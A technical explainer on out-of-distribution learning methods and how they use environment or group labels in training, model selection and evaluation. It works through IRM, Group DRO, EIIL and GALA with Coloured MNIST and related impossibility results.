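# Out-of-distribution methods with and without environment labels

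## What environment labels are and where methods use them

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples, and it usually stays accurate only while new examples resemble the old ones. A tumour detector trained on one hospital's slides may do badly on another's. Researchers call such changed conditions out-of-distribution, and they have proposed many training methods to help models hold up under them. Some of these methods require each training example to have an environment label, which records where or how somebody collected it, as well as the usual input and correct answer. Others infer the labels from the data, need them only for a small part of the work, or do without them. Labelling can take no extra work, as when the hospital's name is already in the file, or a great deal, as when somebody has to look at every picture.

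*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a neural network can do well by learning to label green scenes as cows. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of cows on pasture in the first and 90% in the second.

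Each country is an *environment* (a *domain* in many papers), which is a condition under which part of the data was collected. A photograph's *environment label* identifies the country it came from, while its *class label* is the answer the model must predict, here "cow" or "camel". The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the class label is the same in every environment, whereas the background is a *spurious feature* because that relation changes between environments.

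Suppose 80% of cows in the first country and 90% in the second are photographed on pasture, compared with 20% and 10% of camels. If both animals are equally common and each country supplies the same number of photographs, a green background means a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Pooling the photographs gives a single figure of 85%, which looks as reliable as any other pattern in the data. Environment labels make it possible to see that the figure differs between countries. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that machine-learning practice routinely discards this information, as when the curators of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled together digits from writers who had worked under different conditions.

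A *group* is a combination of a class and one other attribute, such as "cow on sand", and a *group label* records it. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably, as do many other papers, but environment labels and group labels require different work from the people who supply them. To label a photograph "cow on sand", someone must already suspect that backgrounds are the problem and then check the background of each picture. Recording the country as an environment label requires no such suspicion, but the countries must differ in how often each animal appears on each background. If 80% of the cows stood on pasture in both countries, and the camels' backgrounds were also alike, the country label would carry no information about backgrounds.

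Environment labels divide some real datasets much more finely than others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains ten datasets in which every example has an input, a class label (or other target) and an environment label. The environment is the hospital for tissue slides, the camera for wildlife photographs and the scaffold (the core structure) for molecules. The tissue dataset has 5 hospitals, and the molecule dataset has 120,084 scaffolds.

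### What the average hides

Take a classifier that is right on 97% of the photographs in a large part of the data, 95% of the total, and right on only 60% of the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.9515.$$

The model's 95% average accuracy doesn't show that it gets two in five cows on sand wrong. The average would be less than two points higher if the model were 97% accurate everywhere. The same model would be only 78.5% accurate in a place where cows on sand make up half of the pictures.

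*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here it is 60%, which makes the failure clear. Average and worst-group accuracy can also rank models in opposite orders. A second classifier that reaches 95% on the large part and 90% on the small one has an average of 94.75%, slightly below the first, although it makes three quarters fewer errors on cows on sand.

### Four objectives, and where the index enters

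Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th input, $y_i$ for its class label, $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for a loss that measures the error on one example. Ordinary training, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

No environment index appears anywhere, and shuffling the examples changes nothing.

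The other objectives split the data in some way. With an environment label $e_i$ on each example, one can compute a separate average loss for each environment $e$, which contains $n_e$ examples:

$$R^e(f) = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i:\, e_i = e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

A toy problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much depends on how a method uses these averages. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the target is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance $\sigma^2$. A second variable, $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, is an effect of the target, and its noise has variance 1. The two environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a slope of 1 in both. Regressing it on $X_2$ alone gives a slope of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$, which is about 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. The relation between $X_2$ and $Y$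 therefore changes between environments, much as the meaning of a green background did. ERM still relies on $X_2$ because it predicts $Y$ with much less noise. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, minimizing squared loss puts a weight of about 0.94 on $X_2$ and 0.06 on $X_1$. If $X_2$ later breaks, for example because a sensor sticks at a million, the predictions become worthless.

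*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set it out, replaces the overall average with the largest of several averages:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

The index $g_i$ determines which average each training example counts toward, and the maximum selects the worst average. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each pair of class and spurious attribute, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. The method uses $g$ only during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) replaces the groups with environments, so the formula protects the worst environment instead of the worst pair of class and attribute. If the environments are countries, for example, cows on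 sand no longer have their own average and are averaged with the other examples from their country.

Minimising the worst-environment loss also fails to select the invariant feature. In the toy problem, the environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ always has the higher loss, so minimising the maximum means fitting that environment alone, and the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.94 to about 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the minimiser of a worst-environment objective is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Reweighting is enough when the problem is a small group with little effect on the average loss, but it does not help in the toy problem because every weighting of the environments favours $X_2$.

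*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' own proposal, compares the environments with one another. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns inputs into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and it requires that one and the same $w$ be optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e.$$

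The constraint is hard to optimise, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty with strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

The gradient measures whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment $e$. If it is zero in every environment, no other multiplier would reduce the loss in any of them. A rule that uses only $X_2$ cannot meet this condition, because its best multiplier differs between the two environments. Apart from the rule that always predicts zero, the only linear rule in the toy problem whose gradient is exactly zero in both environments puts weight 1 on $X_1$ and weight 0 on $X_2$.

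The environment index appears in both terms, but it matters mainly in the penalty. If all examples are in a single environment, the ERM solution satisfies the constraint automatically, so IRM becomes ERM. Invariance also increases error on familiar data. In the toy problem, the invariant rule has an average squared error of 15 over the two training environments, compared with about 0.94 for ERM. This higher error is the tradeoff for protection against a change in $X_2$ that may not happen.

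*Adversarial domain alignment* uses the environment label as a question for a second network to answer. In the version by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a feature extractor $G_f$ feeds a class predictor $G_y$ and also a domain classifier $G_d$, which tries to tell from the features which environment an example came from. With $n$ examples from a source environment and $n'$ from a target environment, the objective is

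$$\min_{\theta_f, \theta_y} \max_{\theta_d} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_y\big(G_y(G_f(x_i)), y_i\big) \;-\; \lambda \bigg[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_d\big(G_d(G_f(x_i)), e_i\big) + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+n'} \mathcal{L}_d\big(G_d(G_f(x_i)), e_i\big) \bigg].$$

The environment label $e_i$ is the domain classifier's target in the domain loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ and does not appear in the class loss $\mathcal{L}_y$. Training improves the domain classifier while adjusting the features to make it less accurate, ideally until the features no longer reveal the environment.

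Alignment makes the *distribution* of the features the same across environments, whereas IRM requires a stable relation between the features and the class label. These goals can conflict. In the toy problem, the spread of $X_1$ differs between environments, so $X_1$ helps predict the environment and alignment penalises it, even though it is the feature that should be kept. Likewise, if one country has more camels than another, any feature that recognises camels also helps predict the country. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a variant that aligns the features within each class, which requires class labels from every environment.

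### Training, model selection and evaluation

All of these formulas concern training. Labels can enter at two later points as well, and descriptions of methods are often vague about them.

*Model selection* means using scores on held-out validation data to choose hyperparameters, such as $\lambda$ or the learning rate, and when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to do this, because model selection, like training, relies on assumptions about how the test data will differ. They distinguish three procedures. The first holds out part of each training environment, pools these parts and picks the model with the best average accuracy on them, which requires no environment labels. The second leaves out one training environment at a time, trains on the rest and averages the accuracies on the environments left out, so it requires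 environment labels. The third picks the model that does best on validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

If the two classifiers with averages of 95.15% and 94.75% were two stopping points in a single training run, selection by average accuracy would keep the first, which fails on cows on sand. Selection by worst-group accuracy would keep the second, but it needs group labels on the validation set. A method that uses no group labels in training may therefore still depend on them for its success. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Just Train Twice*, whose subtitle describes group robustness "without training group information". Their method gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong, and they tune it by worst-group error on a small validation set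 with group labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) is stricter and counts worst-group selection as oracle selection for any method presented as needing no group information.

That validation set needs to be large enough to measure accuracy on the 5% group reliably. A set of 1,000 photographs would contain about 50 from that group, and an accuracy near 60% measured on 50 photographs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

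When the validation set also lacks group labels, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use worst-*class* accuracy instead, which needs only class labels. Whether this selects the better of the two classifiers depends on which animals make up the 5%. If cows are half of the data and the 5% consists entirely of cows on sand, the first classifier is right on 93.3% of cows and 97% of camels, and the second on 94.5% and 95%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy correctly favors the second. If the 5% contains equal numbers of cows and camels, each classifier is equally accurate on both classes, and selecting by worst-class accuracy again gives the wrong one.

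Validation labels can also be used in training. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps the features learned by ERM and retrains only the last layer on balanced data. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes this practice as using the validation set with group labels to select models, tune hyperparameters and retrain the classifier on frozen features. "Validation only" therefore means that only the validation examples have labels, and those labels may still be used to fit the model.

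The last use is *evaluation*, where labels are hardest to do without. Koh and colleagues typically report average error when the test environments are new, and the highest error over environments when the training environments reappear in different proportions. Computing the highest error, like computing worst-group accuracy, requires labels on the test data. Showing that a method improves the worst group without labels therefore requires a dataset that has them.

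### Levels of access

The comparisons between methods come down to how much of this information a practitioner has.

| Level of access | What is on record | In the cow and camel photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels throughout | An environment or group label on every training and validation example | The country, or "cow on sand", on every picture |
| Labels for validation only | Labels on a smaller held-out set | Backgrounds checked on 1,000 pictures |
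| Auxiliary variables | Side information that hints at the environment without naming it | Date and coordinates from the camera |
| Inferred environments | No labels; an algorithm partitions the training data | Pictures sorted by the behaviour of a first model |
| No partition | No labels and no partition | Extra weight on pictures with a high loss |

Creager and colleagues remark that hospitals may have plenty of side information, such as device or department identifiers, but no obvious way to turn it into environments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) raises the concern that methods using group labels assume somebody already knows which groups matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO and DFR need group labels on at least a representative subset of the data, which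 practitioners rarely have.

To infer environments, Creager and colleagues start from the formula for $R^e$ and look for the place where the label does its work. It is the condition $e_i = e$, a yes or no for each example. They replace it with a probability $q_i(e)$ that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$:

$$\tilde R^e(\Phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i).$$

They then take a fixed reference model, usually one trained with ERM, and choose the probabilities that maximize its IRM penalty. They train a new model on the resulting environments as if they were real. If the reference model relies entirely on backgrounds, the ideal split has cows on pasture and camels on sand in one environment, and cows on sand and camels on pasture in the other. The same substitution works for Group DRO. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) applies Group DRO's worst-group objective to algorithm-discovered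 groups in medical images with missing records.

*CVaR DRO*, which Liu and colleagues use for comparison, needs no partition. It minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest current loss. This guards against high loss on every possible group of that size, including groups that correspond to nothing in the world. The first classifier above is wrong on 4.85% of all photographs. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a loss that only counts mistakes, the "worst group" contains all of these mistakes and has an error rate of 97%, while the error rate on the true small group is 40%. More than half of the mistakes (2.85 of the 4.85 points) come from the large part of the data, so an objective that focuses on high losses will put much of its weight on ordinary hard examples.

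Some information still has to come from outside the pooled data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates the known result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable, so no algorithm can identify the stable feature in general without side information. Methods without environment labels rely on assumptions instead, for instance that the spurious feature is easier to learn. Alavi's approach relies on edits, such as replacing the background, and someone or something must judge whether each edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

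Papers use "label-free" and similar terms differently, which can mislead readers. Here, "label-free" means that a method uses no environment or group labels, but some papers use the word for methods without *class* labels. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) divides methods into "group-supervised" and "group-unsupervised" according to the labels available during training, so a "group-unsupervised" method may still use group labels for model selection. Ganin and colleagues call their target data "unlabeled" because it has no class labels, but every target example still has an environment label, which the method needs.

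## Coloured digits and the limits of inference without labels

Coloured MNIST is a dataset of tinted handwritten digits for testing whether a method can learn to ignore a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues made it for their work on IRM. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped each image's label with probability 0.25, so even a model that reads every digit correctly scores only 75%. They then tinted each image red or green based on the resulting label. Colour agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

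Shape is therefore the invariant feature and colour the spurious one. But colour predicts the label better in the pooled training data, where it is right 85% of the time. When Creager and colleagues trained a network on these data with ERM, its accuracy was 86.3% on the training set and 13.8% on the test set, far worse than guessing. IRM, which had the environment labels, reached 65.5% on the test set. Because the dataset's designers chose how often shape and colour each match the label, one can calculate how a method should perform and compare that with its actual results.

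### How EIIL chooses a partition

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, freezes a reference classifier, finds the partition of the training examples that most violates invariance for it, and trains a new model on that partition with an invariant learner such as IRM. For Coloured MNIST, a short calculation gives the partition. Suppose the reference classifier looks only at colour and gives the class that the colour suggests a probability of 0.85. Its output, in log-odds, is then $a = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ for one colour and $-a$ for the other. The IRM penalty depends on how the loss changes when one multiplies all outputs by a number $w$ close to 1. With the logistic loss, the derivative at $w = 1$ is

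$$-0.15\,a \approx -0.26 \;\text{ for an image it gets right,} \qquad +0.85\,a \approx +1.47 \;\text{ for an image it gets wrong.}$$

More confident predictions would lower the loss on the correct images and raise it on the mistakes. Over the pooled data the two effects cancel, since $0.85 \times 0.26$ and $0.15 \times 1.47$ are both about 0.22. To make the penalty as large as possible, EIIL prevents this cancellation by putting all the images the classifier got right into one environment and all its mistakes into the other.

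EIIL weights each environment by its share of the data. With this weighting, the derivative has a size of 0.22 in each inferred environment, compared with 0.043 in the environments that the designers recorded. Creager and colleagues prove that, for binary features and a reference model that relies only on the spurious feature, no split violates invariance more than separating the examples the model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

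In the inferred environments, colour agrees with the class 100% and 0% of the time, compared with 90% and 80% under the real labels. Shape agrees 75% of the time in both inferred environments, because whether it matches the class is independent of whether colour does. An invariant learner should therefore drop colour and keep shape. EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the test set, three points more than IRM with the real labels, but the spread between runs is about as large as that gap. Creager and colleagues also call their results optimistic because they reused hyperparameters that earlier authors had tuned with some validation samples.

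The calculation assumed that the reference classifier uses colour. Creager and colleagues tested how much EIIL depends on this assumption by varying the share of flipped class labels. Colour agrees with the class 85% of the time on average at every noise level, so shape is the more reliable predictor when fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. The reference classifier had learned shape, so its mistakes were the images with a misleading shape, and the resulting partition led the final model to ignore shape. With a hand-coded reference classifier that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL therefore needs a reference classifier that relies on the spurious feature, and the training data do not guarantee one.

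### Two processes with the same pooled data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) developed this weakness into a general argument in *ZIN*. They built MCOLOR, a variant of Coloured MNIST in which colour is the invariant feature and shape the spurious one, but the pooled data have exactly the same distribution as in Coloured MNIST.

Let the binary variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ stand for shape, colour and class. In Coloured MNIST, $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. In MCOLOR, $X_2$ is a fair coin flip, $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85, and $X_1$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

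In both datasets the two features' errors are independent, so each entry in the table below is a product of two probabilities. For example, the entry for "both agree" in environment 1 of Coloured MNIST is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The pooled rows are simple averages because the environments are the same size.

| | Both agree with the class | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
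|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Coloured MNIST, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| **Coloured MNIST, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| MCOLOR, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| MCOLOR, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| **MCOLOR, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

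The pooled rows are identical. The two classes are equally common in both datasets and the errors fall equally on each class, so the pooled joint distribution of shape, colour and class is also the same. Someone with only the pooled data would find that colour predicts the class correctly 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time in either case, and more images would not help them tell the datasets apart.

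With environment labels, we can tell that shape is the stable feature in Coloured MNIST and colour is the stable feature in MCOLOR. Adding the first two entries in a row gives the reliability of shape, which is 75% in both environments of Coloured MNIST but 80% and 70% in MCOLOR. Adding the first and third entries gives the reliability of colour, which is 80% and 90% in Coloured MNIST but 85% in both environments of MCOLOR.

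The table also shows why inferring the environments does not solve the problem. If the pooled data are split by whether colour agrees with the class, shape is right in $0.6375/0.85 = 75\%$ of one part and $0.1125/0.15 = 75\%$ of the other, so shape looks invariant. If they are split by whether shape agrees with the class, colour is right in $0.6375/0.75 = 85\%$ of one part and $0.2125/0.25 = 85\%$ of the other, so colour looks invariant. Both splits are possible in both datasets. EIIL picks the split by colour because ERM relies on the more reliable feature, and it will do so whichever process produced the images.

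Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and tested them on images in which the spurious feature agreed with the class only 10% of the time. The methods included EIIL and LfF ("learning from failure"), which trains a biased network alongside the main one and gives extra weight to the examples the biased network gets wrong.

| Method | Environment labels in training | Test accuracy, Coloured MNIST (%) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (%) |
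|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No, but told the feature | 72.1 | 85.0 |

A rule that follows colour alone would score 10% on the Coloured MNIST test and 85% on the MCOLOR test. A rule that follows shape alone would score 75% and 10%. ERM and LfF score close to the colour rule and EIIL scores close to the shape rule, so each does well on one dataset and badly on the other. Of the four methods, only IRM relies on a different feature in each dataset.

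The training accuracies alone show the same thing. ERM reached 86.4% on Coloured MNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR, LfF 76.7% and 76.6%, and EIIL 72.5% and 74.0%. For these methods the two training sets were statistically the same, and each method learned roughly the same model from both. By contrast, IRM reached 71.4% on Coloured MNIST and 84.9% on MCOLOR.

MCOLOR may seem a perverse task because we know what digits are and that nobody sorts them by colour, but the pooled table does not contain that knowledge. With less familiar images, such as stained tissue slides, it may take an expert to say whether a difference in colour is a quirk of the laboratory or part of the diagnosis.

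### The impossibility theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. It applies to any distribution $P(X, Y)$ that results from pooling several environments, with invariant features $X_v$, which they define as the direct causes of $Y$, and spurious features $X_s$ that are related to the class. Another choice of invariant and spurious features, with at least part of $X_s$ now counted as invariant, generates exactly the same $P(X, Y)$ when combined with some noise variables.

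With a single invariant feature, the proof comes down to one identity:

$$P(X_s)\; P(Y \mid X_s)\; P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

The left-hand side describes generating the data by drawing the old spurious feature, then the class given that feature, and then the old invariant feature given both. Every joint distribution factorises this way, so such a process always exists, and in it $X_s$ is a cause of $Y$. When there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

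The theorem rules out only a method that finds the invariant features in every dataset from inputs and class labels alone. A method could still find them in many datasets, and EIIL did match IRM on Coloured MNIST. The proof also does not show that the alternative process is plausible. The construction may require an odd dependence of $X_v$ on both $Y$ and $X_s$, and the proof constructs only the pooled distribution, not environments in which the newly spurious feature varies. The digit example supplies such environments for one case.

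The theorem also covers only pairs of inputs and class labels. It does not apply to data with additional information, such as the auxiliary variables, like time or place, that Lin and colleagues use in their own method, ZIN. It does not guarantee that environment labels will be enough where they exist.

Lin and colleagues ask the inventors of methods without environment labels to state the assumptions those methods rely on. EIIL, LfF and *Just Train Twice* all need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature. *Heterogeneous risk minimisation* (HRM), which alternates between inferring environments and learning invariant features, instead assumes that the clusters it finds differ more in their spurious features than in their causal ones.

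When Lin and colleagues ran HRM on a simulated two-class task, its accuracy was about 50% in all six settings, no better than guessing. On a house-price dataset, HRM beat ERM in the worst test period, with a mean squared error of 0.57 against 0.67. The assumption evidently suits only some data, and one cannot tell from the pooled data whether it holds.

Lin and colleagues also object that EIIL gives every example its own probability, so the partition can depend on the class. In the extreme case, one environment would hold all the low digits and the other all the high ones. The environment would then determine the class, no feature would keep the same relation to the class in both environments, and an invariant learner would have no feature to use. This doesn't happen with the colour-only classifier in the calculation above, because a split by class leaves the derivative at zero in both environments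 and so produces no penalty. But no proof rules out milder versions when the reference classifier uses both shape and colour. Some of its mistakes will then come from misleading shapes, and the partition will make shape look unstable too.

### A reply from work on graphs

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) accept that inference without labels is impossible in general and look for the smallest set of assumptions that would make it possible. They claim that these assumptions resolve the digit example without any auxiliary variables. Their data are graphs, which consist of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

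Their simplest model is the *two-piece graph*. The class $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The graph has an invariant piece, which differs from the class at a fixed rate $\alpha$, and a spurious piece, which differs from it at a rate $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment $e$. Each environment is therefore a pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$. In this notation, Coloured MNIST has the environments (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1), and MCOLOR has (0.15, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.3).

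*Variation sufficiency*, the first assumption, requires that each spurious piece's relation to the class differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant piece's relation stays the same. Without this variation, the spurious and invariant pieces cannot be told apart, even with environment labels.

Some methods try to create the missing variation by splitting graphs into an estimated invariant piece and an estimated spurious piece, then recombining pieces from different graphs. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail badly. If the method mistakes each piece for the other, each new graph takes its class label from the graph that supplied the spurious piece, while its truly invariant piece comes from a randomly chosen graph. Starting from (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), the new environment is (0.5, 0.15), in which the invariant link has disappeared and the spurious link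 is as strong as before.

Even with enough variation, two different sets of environments can provably share one pooled distribution, so any learning algorithm must fail on one of the two sets. For example, pooling the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) gives (0.2, 0.2), where the two features are equally reliable and one could swap them without changing the distribution.

To exclude such cases, they add *variation consistency*, which they write as $H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$ in every training environment. Here $C$ and $S$ are the variables behind the invariant and the spurious piece, and the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain each remains once the class is known, so a lower value means a stronger link to the class. They explain this to mean that the same piece must have the stronger link in all environments. The illustration breaks this rule because the spurious piece is the more reliable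 of the two in the environment where it errs 10% of the time and the less reliable in the one where it errs 30% of the time.

Coloured MNIST and MCOLOR both satisfy the two assumptions, yet their pooled tables are identical. In Coloured MNIST, the entropy for shape is 0.81 bits in both environments, and the entropy for colour is 0.72 in one and 0.47 in the other. In MCOLOR, the entropy for colour is 0.61 bits in both environments, and the entropy for shape is 0.72 in one and 0.88 in the other. The two entropies therefore differ in all four environments, and colour has the stronger link in each. Variation sufficiency also holds, since colour varies in Coloured MNIST and shape varies in MCOLOR.

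The claim to have resolved the example is wrong as it stands, because Chen and colleagues' impossibility proof still holds when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unequal. The proof, given in their appendix, starts from a pooled distribution with any $\alpha$ and any $\beta$. It treats $\beta$ as the average of two varying rates in one set of environments and $\alpha$ as the average in the other, and never requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be equal.

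In the two-piece model, variation consistency still reduces what the learner lacks to one fact about the whole dataset, whether the stronger feature is the invariant one. If it is, the invariant feature in the pooled table is colour; otherwise it is shape. The learner could then use this one fact in place of a label on every example. ERM behaves as though the stronger feature were invariant, and EIIL as though it were not.

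Chen and colleagues recognise that people usually don't know the answer, and present their method, GALA, as able to handle both cases. GALA trains an assistant model with ERM and separates the examples the assistant gets right from those it gets wrong. GALA then keeps the part that graphs of the same class have most in common across the two sets.

On the pooled table above, an assistant trained with ERM would learn colour, so the two sets would differ in colour and GALA would keep shape. This is right for Coloured MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. The theorem behind GALA rules out this error by also assuming that the two sets share no information about the spurious piece once the class is known. Whether a given split meets this condition depends on which piece is spurious, which the learner does not know.

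In the experiments, the most likely source of this knowledge is the validation data. For a graph version of Coloured MNIST, Chen and colleagues reversed the link between colour and class in the validation set, as in the test set. For the synthetic two-piece graphs, they weakened the spurious link in the validation set. They used validation performance to choose the final model, the strength of GALA's penalty and the design of the assistant. A model that relies on the unstable piece loses accuracy on such a validation set, so validation accuracy can be used to tell which piece is unstable. The validation set is in effect a second environment, and the researchers know which examples belong to it.

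The other methods in the comparison had the same validation sets, so differences in validation data don't explain GALA's advantage over them. On two-piece graphs where the spurious link was much stronger than the invariant one, GALA reached 72.5%, against 46.2% for the best competitor. Where the invariant link was stronger, it matched the best competitor. On the graph version of Coloured MNIST, GALA reached 68.9%, EIIL 23.6% and ERM 21.6%. IRM reached 20.3% with two randomly drawn environments, which suggests that its penalty helps little without a meaningful partition.

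No two synthetic datasets in GALA's experiments had the same two correlation strengths swapped between the invariant and spurious features. The experiments therefore never tested GALA on a pair like Coloured MNIST and MCOLOR, and without informative validation data GALA could not succeed on both.

### Limits that remain with labels

Environment labels cannot expose a spurious feature whose relation to the class is the same in every training environment, as in the example of cows that stand on pasture equally often in both countries. Creager and colleagues note that IRM's guarantee requires restrictive conditions, such as linear data and many environments, and that on some non-linear data its practical penalty has several optima, some of which are not invariant.

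Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, put numbers on what labelled environments can deliver. They study a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which each input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant and the rest spurious:

$$Y = \langle w^*, X_{\text{inv}} \rangle + \epsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \eta^{(e)}.$$

The vector $\mu^{(e)}$ describes how the spurious features follow the target in environment $e$. If it is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features.

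Even when spurious correlations vary across environments, the variation may leave some spurious directions untouched. Two environments provide one difference, and each further environment adds at most one more independent difference. Exposing all $d - k$ spurious directions this way therefore takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments. With 20 features, 4 of them invariant, that means 17 environments, more than many datasets have. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more orderly way. The digit example has only one spurious feature, so two environments suffice.

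For the amount of data, Zhou and colleagues find a threshold. The critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* = C_0\, \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\, \gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments, $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features differ between them, and $C_0$ depends on the noise and on how well the differences cover all directions. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, every estimator has a worst-case error that stays above a fixed constant. With more than twice $n^*$, there is an estimator whose error shrinks as data accumulate. Multiplying both sides by $|\mathcal{E}|$ gives the total over all environments, and the number of environments drops out. Spreading the same examples over more environments therefore brings no saving unless the new environments are more different, whereas halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required. These formulas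 assume that the problem is already well behaved near the solution, so they are a better guide to proportions than to actual sample sizes.

Their own trial with coloured digits is harder to interpret than the theory. (Their version must have less label noise than the standard one, because its accuracies go well above 75%.) When the two training environments had the same link between colour and class, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 61% and ERM 54%. When the links differed by 0.8, IRM reached 84% and ERM 76%. The greater diversity helped ERM almost as much as IRM, although ERM doesn't use environment labels, so IRM's lead grew only from 7 points to 8. IRM has nothing to compare when the environments are identical, so its 7-point lead there must come from something else, perhaps a side effect of the penalty or of tuning.

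Zhou and colleagues also argue that finding the invariant features can take too much computation even when labels and data are plentiful. They construct problems with a single invariant direction and as few as two environments. An exhaustive search can find the direction from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can, assuming that a certain sparse prediction problem is itself hard. Related conjectures about finding hidden clusters in random networks motivate this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues say they have not derived it from those conjectures.

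The construction also limits what one can conclude about spurious features. It takes a prediction problem that is hard by assumption and adds one column whose relationship with the target differs across environments. With environment labels, one can identify that column by comparing its covariance with the target in each environment. Finding the one predictive direction among the other columns is the hard part, and it would be just as hard without the spurious column.

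The result also concerns the worst case. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which fast methods work, and they think Coloured MNIST roughly satisfies one of them. On synthetic data that they designed to be difficult, with 4 invariant features among 20, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. The search had to check only 4,845 sets of four features, but with 40 invariant features among 200 it would have to check about $10^{42}$ sets.

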